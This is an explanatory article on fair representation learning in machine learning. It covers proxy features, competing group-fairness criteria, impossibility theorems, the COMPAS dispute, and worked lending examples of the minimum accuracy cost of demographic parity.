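# Fair Representation Learning and the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Group Parity

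## What a fair representation is and why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

Fair representation learning is a branch of machine learning that transforms records about people before anyone uses them to make decisions. The transformation should make one fact about each person, such as sex, race or age, hard to recover while keeping as much of the other information as possible. A bank, an employer or a hospital then builds its prediction models on the transformed records. Those models should treat the groups alike even if the people who built them did not consider fairness. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) turned the idea into a learning algorithm, and researchers have since produced many variants. The transformation usually lowers accuracy, because group membership often helps predict the outcome.

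### Classifiers, features and recorded outcomes

A classifier is a rule for guessing something an organisation does not know about a person from what it does know. A lender, for example, might use an applicant's income, debts and address, called the features, X, to predict whether the applicant will repay. The lender gathers past cases for which it also has the recorded outcome, Y, with Y = 1 for a loan repaid on time and Y = 0 for any other result. A learning algorithm searches these training examples for patterns that connect X to Y. In the usual set-up, which the textbook chapter *Classification* describes, the algorithm then produces a score for each new applicant, often an estimate of the probability that Y = 1. The lender picks a threshold, and its decision, Ŷ, is to approve applicants who score above it and refuse the rest.

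Recorded outcomes can differ from the outcomes a classifier is meant to predict. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, give the example of courts that want to predict who will commit another crime. The records show who was arrested, not who committed a crime, and police arrest more people in the communities they patrol more heavily. A classifier that fits these records well will reproduce their skew.

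The protected attribute, S, is the group membership on which decisions should not depend. The Stanford MS&E 125 course text *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* lists race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age and disability for the United States, and adds that the list varies by statute.

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 past applicants whose outcomes are all on file. In group A, 280 of 700 applicants repaid on time, and in group B, 60 of 300 did. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose recorded outcome is positive, so the base rate is 40% in group A and 20% in group B. Differences of this size occur in real data. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) lists base rates for several datasets that fairness researchers use as benchmarks. In Adult, a dataset of American incomes, 31% of the men and 11% of the women earn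 more than $50,000. In a German credit dataset, 73% of borrowers over 25 count as good risks, compared with 58% of younger borrowers.

The simplest measure of unequal treatment compares approval rates and ignores outcomes altogether. It is the demographic parity gap:

gap = | P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B) |

Here P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) is the probability that a member of group A gets a positive decision. For more than two groups, Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning*, use the largest difference between any two of them. Many papers call a gap of zero "statistical parity". If the invented lender approved 34% of each group, 238 people from A and 102 from B, the gap would be zero. If it predicted every recorded outcome correctly, it would approve 280 people from A and 60 from B, and the gap would be 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. A gap can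 therefore arise even when every prediction is correct, and fairness criteria differ on whether a lender should still close it.

### How a model infers what the file no longer contains

Deleting the protected attribute and training on what remains does not ensure fairness, because the remaining data can contain proxy features. These are permitted features, such as a postcode, that can be used to infer the protected attribute. The Stanford text calls this remedy the folk theory of fair machine learning, and researchers call it fairness through unawareness or through blindness.

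Suppose the lender deletes group membership and keeps only each applicant's home district. Suppose also that within each group, northerners and southerners repay at the same rate. The district can then predict repayment only through its link with group membership.

| | North | South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Group B | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Repaid on time | 76 | 264 | 340 |
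| Repayment rate | 24.5% | 38.3% | 34% |

Someone who guesses "B" for every northerner and "A" for every southerner gets 870 of the 1,000 right. Without explicitly making that guess, a learning algorithm gives southerners higher scores because they repay more often. If the lender approves everyone with a score above 30%, it approves every southerner and refuses every northerner. It therefore approves 90% of group A and 20% of group B, a gap of 0.7. A perfect predictor would produce a gap of only 0.2, the difference in base rates, so this blind classifier's gap is more than three times as wide.

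Several weaker clues can together reveal the protected attribute. With no features known, the odds that an applicant belongs to group B are 300 to 700, or 3 to 7. Living in the north is eight times as common in group B (80%) as in group A (10%), so for a northerner the odds rise to 24 to 7, a probability of 77%. Suppose a certain type of bank account is three times as common in group B and, within each group, is unrelated to district. For a northerner with that account, the odds rise to 72 to 7, or 91%. *Classification* gives a real example from web browsing. Visits to the site Pinterest correlated slightly with being female in the United States, far too weakly to identify anyone's sex. But a browsing history contains many such visits, which together allow a fairly accurate guess.

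Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, named this problem redundant encoding, meaning that the rest of the data also encodes the protected attribute, possibly without anyone knowing. Their best-known example is redlining, a practice older than machine learning. It involved refusing or limiting financial services in certain neighbourhoods, generally because the residents were poor or people of colour.

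How well the other features predict the protected attribute varies a good deal between datasets. Ceccon and colleagues trained a separate model on each dataset to make this prediction and measured its AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC was 0.93 for sex in the Adult data, 0.79 for age in the German credit file, and 0.69 for race in COMPAS, a set of American criminal records.

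The same study shows why this matters when the recorded outcomes are biased. Ceccon and colleagues corrupted the training data by relabelling some or all of the disadvantaged group's positive outcomes as negative, then tested the resulting classifiers on uncorrupted data. None of the classifiers received the protected attribute. They compared how often people with a truly positive outcome got a positive prediction in each group. In the Adult data, the difference between men and women was 0.08 before corruption, 0.21 after a fifth of the women's positives were relabelled, and 0.55 after all of them were. In Folktables, an employment dataset with weak proxies for race (AUC 0.68), relabelling all of the disadvantaged group's positives raised the difference only from 0.05 to 0.09. Removing the strongest proxies one at a time weakened the effect, because a model can learn the bias against a group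 only if its features help identify that group.

Lenders already try to go further than deleting the protected attribute. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), written at the American lending company Upstart, reports that they review their models' inputs for features that stand in for a prohibited attribute (ZIP codes, surnames and occupations are typical examples) and usually remove the ones they find. Reviewing features one at a time can miss a set that reveals the group only in combination. Removing a feature also discards its legitimate information. The length of someone's credit history, for example, is correlated with age, which American lenders may not use, but it also helps predict repayment, and the lender must either keep or lose the whole feature. Sharma proposes adjusting the suspect feature instead of dropping it, which is close in spirit to a fair representation, though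 it still treats features one at a time.

Ignoring the protected attribute can also lead to bad decisions about the people this is meant to protect. Dwork and colleagues imagine a society where the most talented members of a minority go into engineering, while the most talented people outside it go into finance. An employer who ignores group membership and looks for finance graduates will overlook the most talented members of the minority. Knowing each applicant's group would help the employer interpret the other features correctly.

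### What the encoder does

Fair representation learning instead uses the protected attribute, S, to remove its traces from the data. An encoder is a function f that turns a person's features X into a representation Z = f(X), which later models receive in place of X. Zemel and colleagues set two competing aims for Z. It should lose any information that identifies the person's group and keep as much other information as possible. The algorithm needs S for the people in the training data to check what it has removed. Some encoders also take S as an input when processing data about new people.

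The district example shows what a fair representation would look like. In the original data, 10% of group A and 80% of group B carry the label "north". Suppose an encoder with access to S randomly reassigns labels until 31% of each group is labeled "north" (217 people from A and 93 from B). The label then no longer helps predict the group, and any rule based on it will approve both groups at the same rate. It also no longer helps predict repayment, because district mattered only as a proxy in this example, and "north" and "south" now both have a repayment rate of 34%. Income or existing debt would also help predict repayment within each group, and a good encoder is designed to preserve that information.

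If Z has the same distribution in both groups, then so does anything computed from Z alone, including approvals. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) gives a version of this result for imperfect encoders. No classifier that uses only Z can have a demographic parity gap larger than the statistical distance between the two groups' distributions of Z. This distance is the largest difference between the groups' rates of "yes" that any yes-or-no rule using only Z can produce. For the original district label, it is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, exactly the gap that the lender produced by approving the south. The lender had unintentionally chosen the most unequal rule that the feature allowed.

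### One producer, many consumers

The bound holds for every classifier, including ones that do not exist yet, which is why it makes sense to put the effort into the data. A trusted data producer can build the encoder once and hand out Z, and any number of data consumers can then train any classifier they like on it.

Dwork and colleagues introduced this separation between a trusted data owner and an untrusted vendor. Their example came from a 2010 newspaper report about a tracking network that sorted website visitors into 66 market segments. Capital One used the segments to decide which credit card to show each visitor, and the worry was that members of minorities would see worse offers. In the proposed arrangement, the network would assign people to segments under a fairness constraint, and the card company could use the segments however it liked. The constraint required that any two people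 who are similar for the purpose at hand have similar chances of landing in each segment, which is different from group parity. It assumed a public measure of how similar people are. Zemel and colleagues kept the two-party design but dropped this assumption. Their algorithm learned the mapping from data, with parity between groups as one of its goals.

*Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) gives a lending example in which a credit bureau is the producer, a bank is the consumer, and a government authority oversees both. The bureau does not need the bank's repayment records. Pouget and colleagues place all the parties inside one company, where several teams want to use the same customer data. Without a shared representation, management would have to audit every team's model separately.

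Madras and colleagues want this promise to cover both an indifferent consumer, who cares only about accuracy, and an adversarial one, who sets out to discriminate. *FARE* (2022), a later method, makes the same promise and adds a certificate, which is an upper limit on the unfairness of any classifier trained on Z. The producer calculates this limit from a finite sample, and it holds with high probability.

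Two conditions limit what the producer can offer. First, the consumer must work from Z alone. A bank that adds surnames from its own files reintroduces a proxy for group membership. Second, the producer must have removed the group information, not just hidden it from the model used to check for it. Chouldechova and Roth warn that a consumer with a more powerful model may recover group information that the producer's model could not find.

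### Three places to intervene

The invented lender could also narrow the gap without changing its data. It could change the training objective, the quantity that the learning algorithm tries to minimise, by adding to the usual measure of error a penalty that grows with the demographic parity gap. The algorithm would then give up some accuracy for a smaller gap. Or the lender could train an ordinary classifier and accept applicants from group B at a lower score than applicants from group A. Researchers call changes to the data pre-processing, changes to the objective in-processing, and changes to the finished model's output post-processing. Of the 341 publications in the survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), 123 used pre-processing, 212 in-processing and 56 post-processing, and some used more than one.

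The choice of method depends partly on what a party can access. Another survey, *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023), explains that pre-processing suits a party that has the training data but not necessarily the model. In-processing requires access to the model during training, while post-processing needs only the model's outputs. Setting a separate threshold for each group, however, requires the lender to know each applicant's group at the moment of decision, and American law calls the use of a protected attribute to make decisions disparate treatment. An encoder that takes S as an input for new applicants has the same problem.

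Some pre-processing methods produce no new representation. One such method changes some of the recorded outcomes in the training data until the base rates match across groups. McNamara and colleagues object that a bank has little reason to predict an altered outcome well when its profits depend on the real one, so they transform X and leave Y unchanged.

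## Choosing which kind of equality to require

Demographic parity compares only approval rates, so a lender can satisfy it in ways that few people would call fair. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections to it. First, a lender could choose reliable applicants from group A and choose more or less at random from group B, as long as the approval rates matched. This can happen without ill will if the lender has little data about group B. Second, parity rules out a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ between the groups, although such a predictor only reproduces what actually happens. Other criteria therefore consider the recorded outcome, or how similar two people are.

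### Five other criteria

Equalized odds means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. In lending, the true positive rate is the share of applicants who would repay that the lender approves. The false positive rate is the share of applicants who would not repay that it approves anyway. In symbols:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = B), for both y = 0 and y = 1

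Requiring equal true positive rates addresses the complaint of a reliable applicant who had a worse chance of a loan than equally reliable people in the other group. A perfect predictor always meets this criterion. Hardt and colleagues note that it also shifts the burden of poor predictions from the disadvantaged group to the lender, who can respond by collecting better data.

Equal opportunity keeps only the half of this condition that concerns people who would repay:

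P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = B)

It places no restriction on how the lender treats people who would default, and for that reason it usually costs less accuracy.

Calibration by group applies to the score, R, that a model produces before anyone picks a threshold. A given score should correspond to the same observed outcome rate in every group:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, S = A) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, S = B) = r, for every score r

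Calibration matters to the person reading the score, because it requires a given score to mean the same thing in every group. If "70%" means a 70% chance of repayment in group A and a 55% chance in group B, a loan officer has a reason to read the same number differently depending on the applicant's group. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) notes that calibration, unlike most of the standard criteria, does not depend on any later decision. The nearest equivalent for yes-or-no decisions is predictive parity, which requires approved applicants to repay at the same rate in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, warns that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity at a particular threshold, because the groups' scores may be spread differently above it.

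Accuracy parity requires equal error rates, and answers the complaint that a system simply works worse for one group. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, define it for a yes-or-no classifier as

P(Ŷ ≠ Y | S = A) = P(Ŷ ≠ Y | S = B)

This criterion counts both kinds of mistake equally, so a lender could meet it by wrongly refusing people in one group and wrongly approving people in the other.

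Individual fairness, the similar-chances rule that Dwork and colleagues proposed for the tracking network, does without groups:

D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)

Here d(x, x′) measures how different two people are for the decision being made, on a scale from 0 to 1. M(x) gives one person's probabilities of each decision, and D is the statistical distance between the two people's sets of probabilities. If two loan applicants are at a distance of 0.05, their chances of approval can differ by at most five percentage points. The rule uses probabilities because any fixed yes-or-no rule must give different decisions to some pair of nearly identical people on either side of its threshold.

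This criterion responds to the complaint that equal group averages don't protect any particular individual. It is difficult to apply because someone has to choose the distance d. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a young, obese person and an old, fit one, who differ on every visible attribute but may have a similar risk of stroke. Chouldechova and Roth object that agreeing on such a measure would itself require solving a hard fairness problem.

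### The conflict in numbers

Suppose the lender trains a classifier that satisfies equalized odds exactly, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 700 | 300 |
| Would repay | 280 | 60 |
| Approved, would repay | 224 | 48 |
| Approved, would not repay | 42 | 24 |
| Approval rate | 38% | 24% |
| Repayment rate among the approved | 84% | 67% |
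| Wrong decisions | 14% | 12% |

None of the other group criteria in the table is met. A bank manager who looks only at the loan book sees that a third of the approved borrowers in group B default, twice the share in group A, and may conclude that the lender held group B to a lower standard. A campaigner who looks only at approval rates may conclude that the lender held group B to a higher one.

A group with base rate p has an approval rate of FPR + p × (TPR − FPR), where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If those rates match across groups, the approval rates differ by (TPR − FPR) times the difference in base rates, here 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. This gap in approval rates closes only if the base rates are equal or if TPR = FPR, and TPR = FPR means that approval is independent of repayment.

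Chouldechova derived a similar relation for predictive parity. If PPV is the share of approved applicants who repay, then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose the lender wants approved borrowers in group B to repay at the same 84% rate as those in group A, and keeps the true positive rate at 80%. The formula then gives a false positive rate of 3.75% in group B. The lender may approve only 9 of the group's 240 non-repayers, down from 24, so equalized odds no longer holds. In general, predictive parity and equalized odds conflict whenever base rates differ and the lender approves some repayers and some non-repayers in each group.

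*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved the corresponding result for scores. It considered calibration by group and two balance conditions, which require the average score to be the same in both groups for people with a positive outcome, and likewise for people with a negative outcome. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

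In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate p. If repayers have an average score of u and non-repayers an average of v in both groups, then p = pu + (1 − p)v, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = v/(1 − u). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so both groups must have the same base rate, unless u = 1 and v = 0, which means the scores predict everyone's outcome with certainty.

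Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a lender can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. This holds for any way of assigning scores, including human judgement. *The impossibility of "fairness"* (Miconi, 2017) showed that the conflict also arises for a wide range of other statistics.

### The COMPAS dispute

These theorems arose from a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that Northpointe sells to American courts. It scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending, and judges use the scores in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. A positive prediction here harms the defendant.

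In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did, it had rated Black defendants low-risk only about half as often as white defendants. Northpointe replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity, and outside researchers showed that its scores were calibrated by race.

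Chouldechova reanalysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides were right about the numbers. COMPAS was approximately calibrated, and it met predictive parity when the cutoff for "high risk" was 4 or above, but its error rates differed by race at every cutoff. Because the recorded reoffending rate was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants, a tool with predictive parity had to have unequal error rates. Some critics had called ProPublica's cutoff of 4 too low and suggested 7, but error rates were still substantially unequal at 7.

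Chouldechova also calculated how the imbalance could affect sentencing. Suppose a high-risk rating brings the maximum penalty and a low-risk rating the minimum. Among people who will not reoffend, the two groups' average penalties then differ by the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. The impossibility theorem shows that adjusting the tool cannot satisfy everyone, but it does not reduce this harm. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) describes the theorem as turning a statistical disagreement into a philosophical one.

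### What people assume about the data

Part of that disagreement is about what the records measure. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes the construct space, which contains the qualities a decision ought to rest on, from the observed space, which contains the measurements that stand in for them. A college may care about an applicant's perseverance but have only a survey score. Since nobody can see the construct space, everyone has to assume something about it.

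Friedler and colleagues describe two such assumptions. Under "what you see is what you get", the measurements are essentially accurate. Under "we're all equal", the groups do not differ in the qualities that matter, so any difference in the records comes from how society produced or measured them. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) expresses both in terms of the true outcome Y′, which may differ from the recorded outcome Y. The first assumption is that Y′ = Y, and the second is that Y′ is independent of S.

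The invented lender's choice depends on whether the base rates of 40% and 20% reflect a real difference in people's ability to repay. Friedler and colleagues' results support treating people with similar records similarly if the difference is real, and parity between groups if the groups are in fact equally able to repay. If neither assumption holds, parity can discriminate against the group that is better at the task, because its members get worse decisions than less able members of the other group.

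"We're all equal" has a second reading, on which the difference is real but stems from circumstances outside people's control, such as school quality, and the decision should disregard it. Better measurement could correct a factual mistake, but it would not settle this kind of disagreement. Chouldechova and Roth note that anyone can observe how much accuracy a correction loses, while its benefits depend on a belief that the world recorded in the data should not be reproduced, and that this asymmetry affects the debate in practice.

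Dwork and colleagues proved that treating similar people similarly leads to demographic parity if and only if the two groups as a whole lie close together under the chosen measure of distance. People who accept this principle of individual fairness can therefore disagree about parity because they disagree about how far apart the groups are.

### The case against parity between groups

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that decision makers should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using protected attributes if they help, and apply one threshold to everyone. A later, expanded version of the paper by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues illustrates this with diabetes screening. In a sample of about 15,000 American adults, 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans had diabetes. A policy of testing everyone with a risk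 of at least 1.5% would cover 81% of the Asian Americans and 69% of the white Americans, which violates demographic parity. Among people without diabetes, it would cover 79% and 67%, which violates equalized odds.

To test 75% of each group, doctors could raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans. Some Asian Americans at fairly high risk would then miss a useful test, and some white Americans at low risk would have a pointless one. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that, for almost every combination of risk distributions, no policy that maximises the benefit to patients has equal screening rates or equal false positive rates. This is because error rates average over everyone, including people far from the threshold, so they depend on how risk is spread within each group as well as on the threshold. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality.

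The diabetes example suits the argument unusually well because there is no practical limit on the number of tests, so one person's test takes nothing from anyone else, and people broadly agree on what a test is worth. Loans and college places are different, and Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a bank might improve the long-run distribution of wealth by setting different standards for different groups. The argument also depends on accurate risk estimates, which may be impossible to get from biased records.

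Corbett-Davies and Goel also consider calibration a weak safeguard. The invented lender could ignore all individual information, score everyone in group A at 0.4 and everyone in group B at 0.2, and set a threshold of 0.3. The scores are perfectly calibrated by group, yet the lender refuses everyone in group B, including the 60 people who would repay. Redlining can work similarly when a bank scores applicants by neighbourhood and disregards their incomes and credit histories.

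### Whether any of the criteria is necessary for fairness

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) argues against the parity criteria with a thought experiment. Each person receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the room, and no other method can predict better.

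Room A happens to contain twelve people with coins labelled 0.75 and eight with coins labelled 0.125. Room B contains ten with coins labelled 0.6 and ten with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land in line with their labels, each room has ten heads, so the base rates are equal. Yet the algorithm predicts heads for 60% of room A and 50% of room B. Its false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, its false negative rate is 10% in room A and 40% in room B, and its overall error rate is 20% in room A and 40% in room B. Of eleven criteria from the literature, the algorithm satisfies only calibration by group. Hedden concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness, since a perfectly fair algorithm violates them all.

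The example shows that an unequal error rate is not unfair in itself. It shows less about sex or race, which, unlike a room number, affect people's features and how others treat them. Hedden acknowledges this difference and allows that a violation may still be evidence of unfairness. According to a reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the criteria remain relevant, and might even be necessary, for some of the most widely used systems, because most machine learning judges people by data about others, whereas each coin's label describes that person's own coin.

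Calibration has critics too. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, describe one case where violating it is unfair and another where it is not. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes the usual argument that a calibrated score "means the same thing" for everyone. People belong to many groups, and a score calibrated for one grouping may be badly miscalibrated for another. Only a perfect predictor can be calibrated within every possible group, because the people an imperfect predictor gets wrong are themselves a group.

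COMPAS scores are approximately calibrated by race, but Corbett-Davies and colleagues report that about 55% of women with a score of 7 reoffend, compared with about 65% of men with the same score. Calibration by race therefore does not establish how likely a Black woman with a score of 7 is to reoffend. Hu argues that the same problem affects any group statistic used to show that an individual was treated fairly.

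Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doubts the whole project of algorithmic fairness, arguing that an algorithm's statistical properties are only loosely related to what happens to people. Hedden similarly advises that when fair predictions lead to unjust results, it may be better to change how people use the predictions, or the social conditions behind them. Both arguments limit what a data producer can promise, because the producer controls Z but not the terms of a loan or the treatment of people whom a bank refuses.

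### From a criterion to an instruction for the encoder

A producer still has to choose a criterion, because each one has a different target for the encoder. For demographic parity, the target is marginal invariance, meaning Z has the same distribution in every group. For equalized odds, it is class-conditional invariance, meaning Z has the same distribution in every group among people with the same outcome Y. *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) describes both links. Each proof is one line long. Let Ŷ = h(Z) be any classifier that uses only Z.

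If Z has the same distribution in both groups, then P(h(Z) = 1 | S = A) = P(h(Z) = 1 | S = B), which is demographic parity.

If the representation Z has the same distribution in groups A and B among people with Y = y, for each y, then P(h(Z) = 1 | Y = y, S = A) = P(h(Z) = 1 | Y = y, S = B), so the classifier h satisfies equalized odds.

Equal opportunity requires the groups' distributions of Z to match only among people with Y = 1. Individual fairness requires an encoder that gives similar people similar distributions of Z, and Dwork and colleagues show that no later processing of Z can undo this property. Accuracy parity has no comparable requirement for the encoder that works for every classifier.

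Calibration, by contrast, is achievable if Z retains enough information that knowing a person's group would not improve the prediction of Y. When base rates differ, this generally means leaving group information in Z. The producer cannot guarantee calibration for every classifier, because the consumer must also estimate the probabilities correctly. Parikh and colleagues show that, outside special cases, neither marginal nor class-conditional invariance is compatible with calibration by group.

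Class-conditional invariance requires the producer to know the outcome Y for the training data, while marginal invariance requires only S. A credit bureau that matches the distribution of Z across groups, both among people who repaid and among people who did not, can promise equalized odds for repayment but not for another outcome, such as fraud. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) does this matching by training one model to predict the group among people with Y = 1 and another among people with Y = 0, and training the encoder to make both models inaccurate.

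The matching can also remove differences that matter. Parikh and colleagues give the example of a disease that tends to be more severe in one group. All the patients have Y = 1, so the encoder has to make the two groups look alike. The same value of Z then stands for a different degree of illness in each group.

Class-conditional invariance limits the approval gap but does not close it. Zhao and colleagues prove that the gap cannot exceed the difference in base rates, which is 0.2 for the invented lender. A perfect predictor has exactly that gap, so class-conditional invariance does not by itself rule out perfect prediction. Marginal invariance rules it out whenever base rates differ, so every classifier trained on Z must make some minimum number of errors.

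## Calculating the least accuracy that parity must cost

Zhao and Gordon calculated this minimum. If a classifier satisfies demographic parity, the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates. Let p_A and p_B be the base rates, and let Err_A and Err_B be the share of each group that gets a wrong decision. Then

Err_A + Err_B ≥ | p_A − p_B |

For the invented lender, the right-hand side is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points. A decision is wrong here if it disagrees with the recorded outcome, so the bound measures a real loss only if the records are right.

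### The proof

The first step concerns a single group. Suppose 40% of group A would repay and the lender approves 34% of the group. At least 6% of the group must then get a wrong decision, however well the lender chooses, because there are more repayers than approvals. With r_A for the approval rate in group A,

Err_A ≥ | p_A − r_A |

The true error rate can be much higher. If the lender refuses ten repayers and approves ten defaulters, it makes twenty mistakes, but its approval rate is the same as if it had made none.

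The second step connects the groups. The distance between two numbers is never longer than a route that passes through other numbers on the way, a rule known as the triangle inequality. Going from p_A to p_B by way of the two approval rates gives

| p_A − p_B | ≤ | p_A − r_A | + | r_A − r_B | + | r_B − p_B |

Under demographic parity, the middle term is zero. By the first step, the other two terms are at most Err_A and Err_B, which proves the bound. So at least one group has an error rate of at least half the difference in base rates, or 10% in the lender's case.

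### Who gets the wrong decisions

Suppose the lender has a perfect predictor and changes as few of its decisions as possible to reach a common approval rate.

| Approval rate in both groups | Wrong decisions in A | Wrong decisions in B | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 60 (20%) | 6% |
| 34% | 42 (6%) | 42 (14%) | 8.4% |
| 30% | 70 (10%) | 30 (10%) | 10% |
| 20% | 140 (20%) | 0 | 14% |

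The 34% row keeps the total number of approvals at 340. In every row the two groups' error rates add up to exactly 20 points, so the bound cannot be improved. The sum is also 20 points for any other common approval rate between 20% and 40%. Outside that range the sum is larger. Approving half of each group, for example, gives error rates of 10% and 30%.

The overall error rate does not show how the lender's mistakes are divided between the groups. It is lowest in the first row, where all the mistakes fall on the smaller group. Even with a perfect predictor, the lowest possible overall error rate under parity is the smaller group's share of applicants multiplied by the difference in base rates, here 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%. If group B made up only 3% of applicants, this minimum would be 0.6%, but a fifth of group B would still get wrong decisions. Zhao and Gordon's bound gives the two groups' error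 rates equal weight, whatever the groups' sizes.

The mistakes also differ in kind. In the first row, the lender gives loans to 60 people in group B who will default. In the last row, it refuses 140 people in group A who would have repaid, and nobody in group B gains a loan. This is called levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. The bound does not distinguish between the two policies.

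### Allowing part of the gap to remain

A lender that only has to keep its demographic parity gap to at most g can make fewer mistakes. The middle term of the triangle inequality is then at most g, so

Err_A + Err_B ≥ | p_A − p_B | − g

With a permitted gap of 5 points, the minimum falls from 20 points to 15. The lender could approve 40% of group A and 35% of group B, making 45 wrong decisions instead of 60. With a permitted gap of 20 points, the minimum is zero, and the lender can use its perfect predictor unchanged.

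A data producer can replace g with the statistical distance between the two groups' distributions of Z, because no classifier that uses only Z can have a larger gap. If an encoder reduces that distance to 0.05, the two groups' error rates will add up to at least 15 points for every bank that relies on Z, whether or not the bank is interested in fairness. Zhao and Gordon also derived versions for two other measures of distance between distributions. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022) derived limits that can show that a given encoder may be worse than necessary. A similar result applies to predictions of numerical values, such as income. According to *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, if the average or another moment of the target differs between groups, a fair predictor must make errors on at least one group.

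### Where the bound applies

The proof uses only base rates and approval rates, so it applies to every encoder, every classifier trained without an encoder, and a loan officer who decides by hand. More data or a larger neural network cannot reduce the loss of accuracy below this minimum. A peer reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), a machine learning conference, objected that the results "are not really about representation learning". The objection is fair, since the loss comes from requiring parity, whatever method is used to reach it.

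The bound sets a minimum for total error, not for the error that parity adds. The equalized-odds classifier described earlier is wrong about 14% of group A and 12% of group B. These rates add up to 26 points, so the bound does not rule out an equally accurate classifier that satisfies parity. The same is true of the Adult data, where the base rates differ by 19.7 points and the error rates of Zhao and Gordon's network added up to 27.5 points when it was trained without regard to fairness. Pushing the network towards parity did raise the sum, to 36 points at the strongest setting.

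When base rates are equal, the bound is zero, but parity can still reduce accuracy. Hedden's two rooms of coins have equal base rates, yet the most accurate predictor predicts heads for 60% of room A and 50% of room B. The way to close that gap with the fewest expected mistakes is to predict heads for two of the coins labelled 0.4 in room B. Each change raises the chance of a mistake from 0.4 to 0.6, so together they add an expected 0.4 mistakes among 40 people. The gap arises because the labels are spread differently in the two rooms, which base rates do not measure.

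The bound does not apply to equalized odds, which allows approval rates to differ by as much as the base rates do. With a gap of that size, the relaxed formula gives a minimum of zero, and Zhao and colleagues recommend class-conditional invariance partly for this reason. A minimum of zero does not guarantee few errors. They add that under equalized odds, neither group's error rate can exceed the sum of the shared false positive and false negative rates. For the classifier with error rates of 14% and 12%, that limit is 10% + 20% = 30%. To guarantee few errors, an encoder that matches the groups within each outcome must also keep both rates low.

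### The exact cost for an imperfect predictor

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, had already compared the best possible classifier under a fairness constraint with the best possible one without it. The difference in accuracy is the loss due to the constraint itself, but calculating it requires much more information than two base rates. For every set of features x, one needs the probability that an applicant with those features will repay and the probability that the applicant belongs to each group.

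If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best unconstrained classifier approves everyone whose chance of repaying is above 50%. A lender that loses more from a default than from a missed customer would use a higher threshold. Menon and Williamson proved that a limit on the demographic parity gap shifts the threshold. When group A has the higher approval rate, the best rule is to approve an applicant if

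P(Y = 1 | x) > 0.5 + λ × [ P(S = A | x) − P(S = A) ]

The number λ sets how much accuracy the lender will give up for a smaller gap, and λ = 0 gives the ordinary classifier. The term in square brackets is positive for applicants who are more likely than average to belong to group A, so they face a higher threshold.

If the lender knows each applicant's group, the rule reduces to one threshold per group. The invented lender has 70% of its applicants in group A, so λ = 0.1 gives thresholds of 53% for group A and 43% for group B. Group B's threshold moves further because the group is smaller. One more approval in group B raises its approval rate by 1/300, while one more refusal in group A lowers its rate by only 1/700. The extra approval therefore narrows the gap more than the extra refusal does, which justifies a larger loss of expected accuracy.

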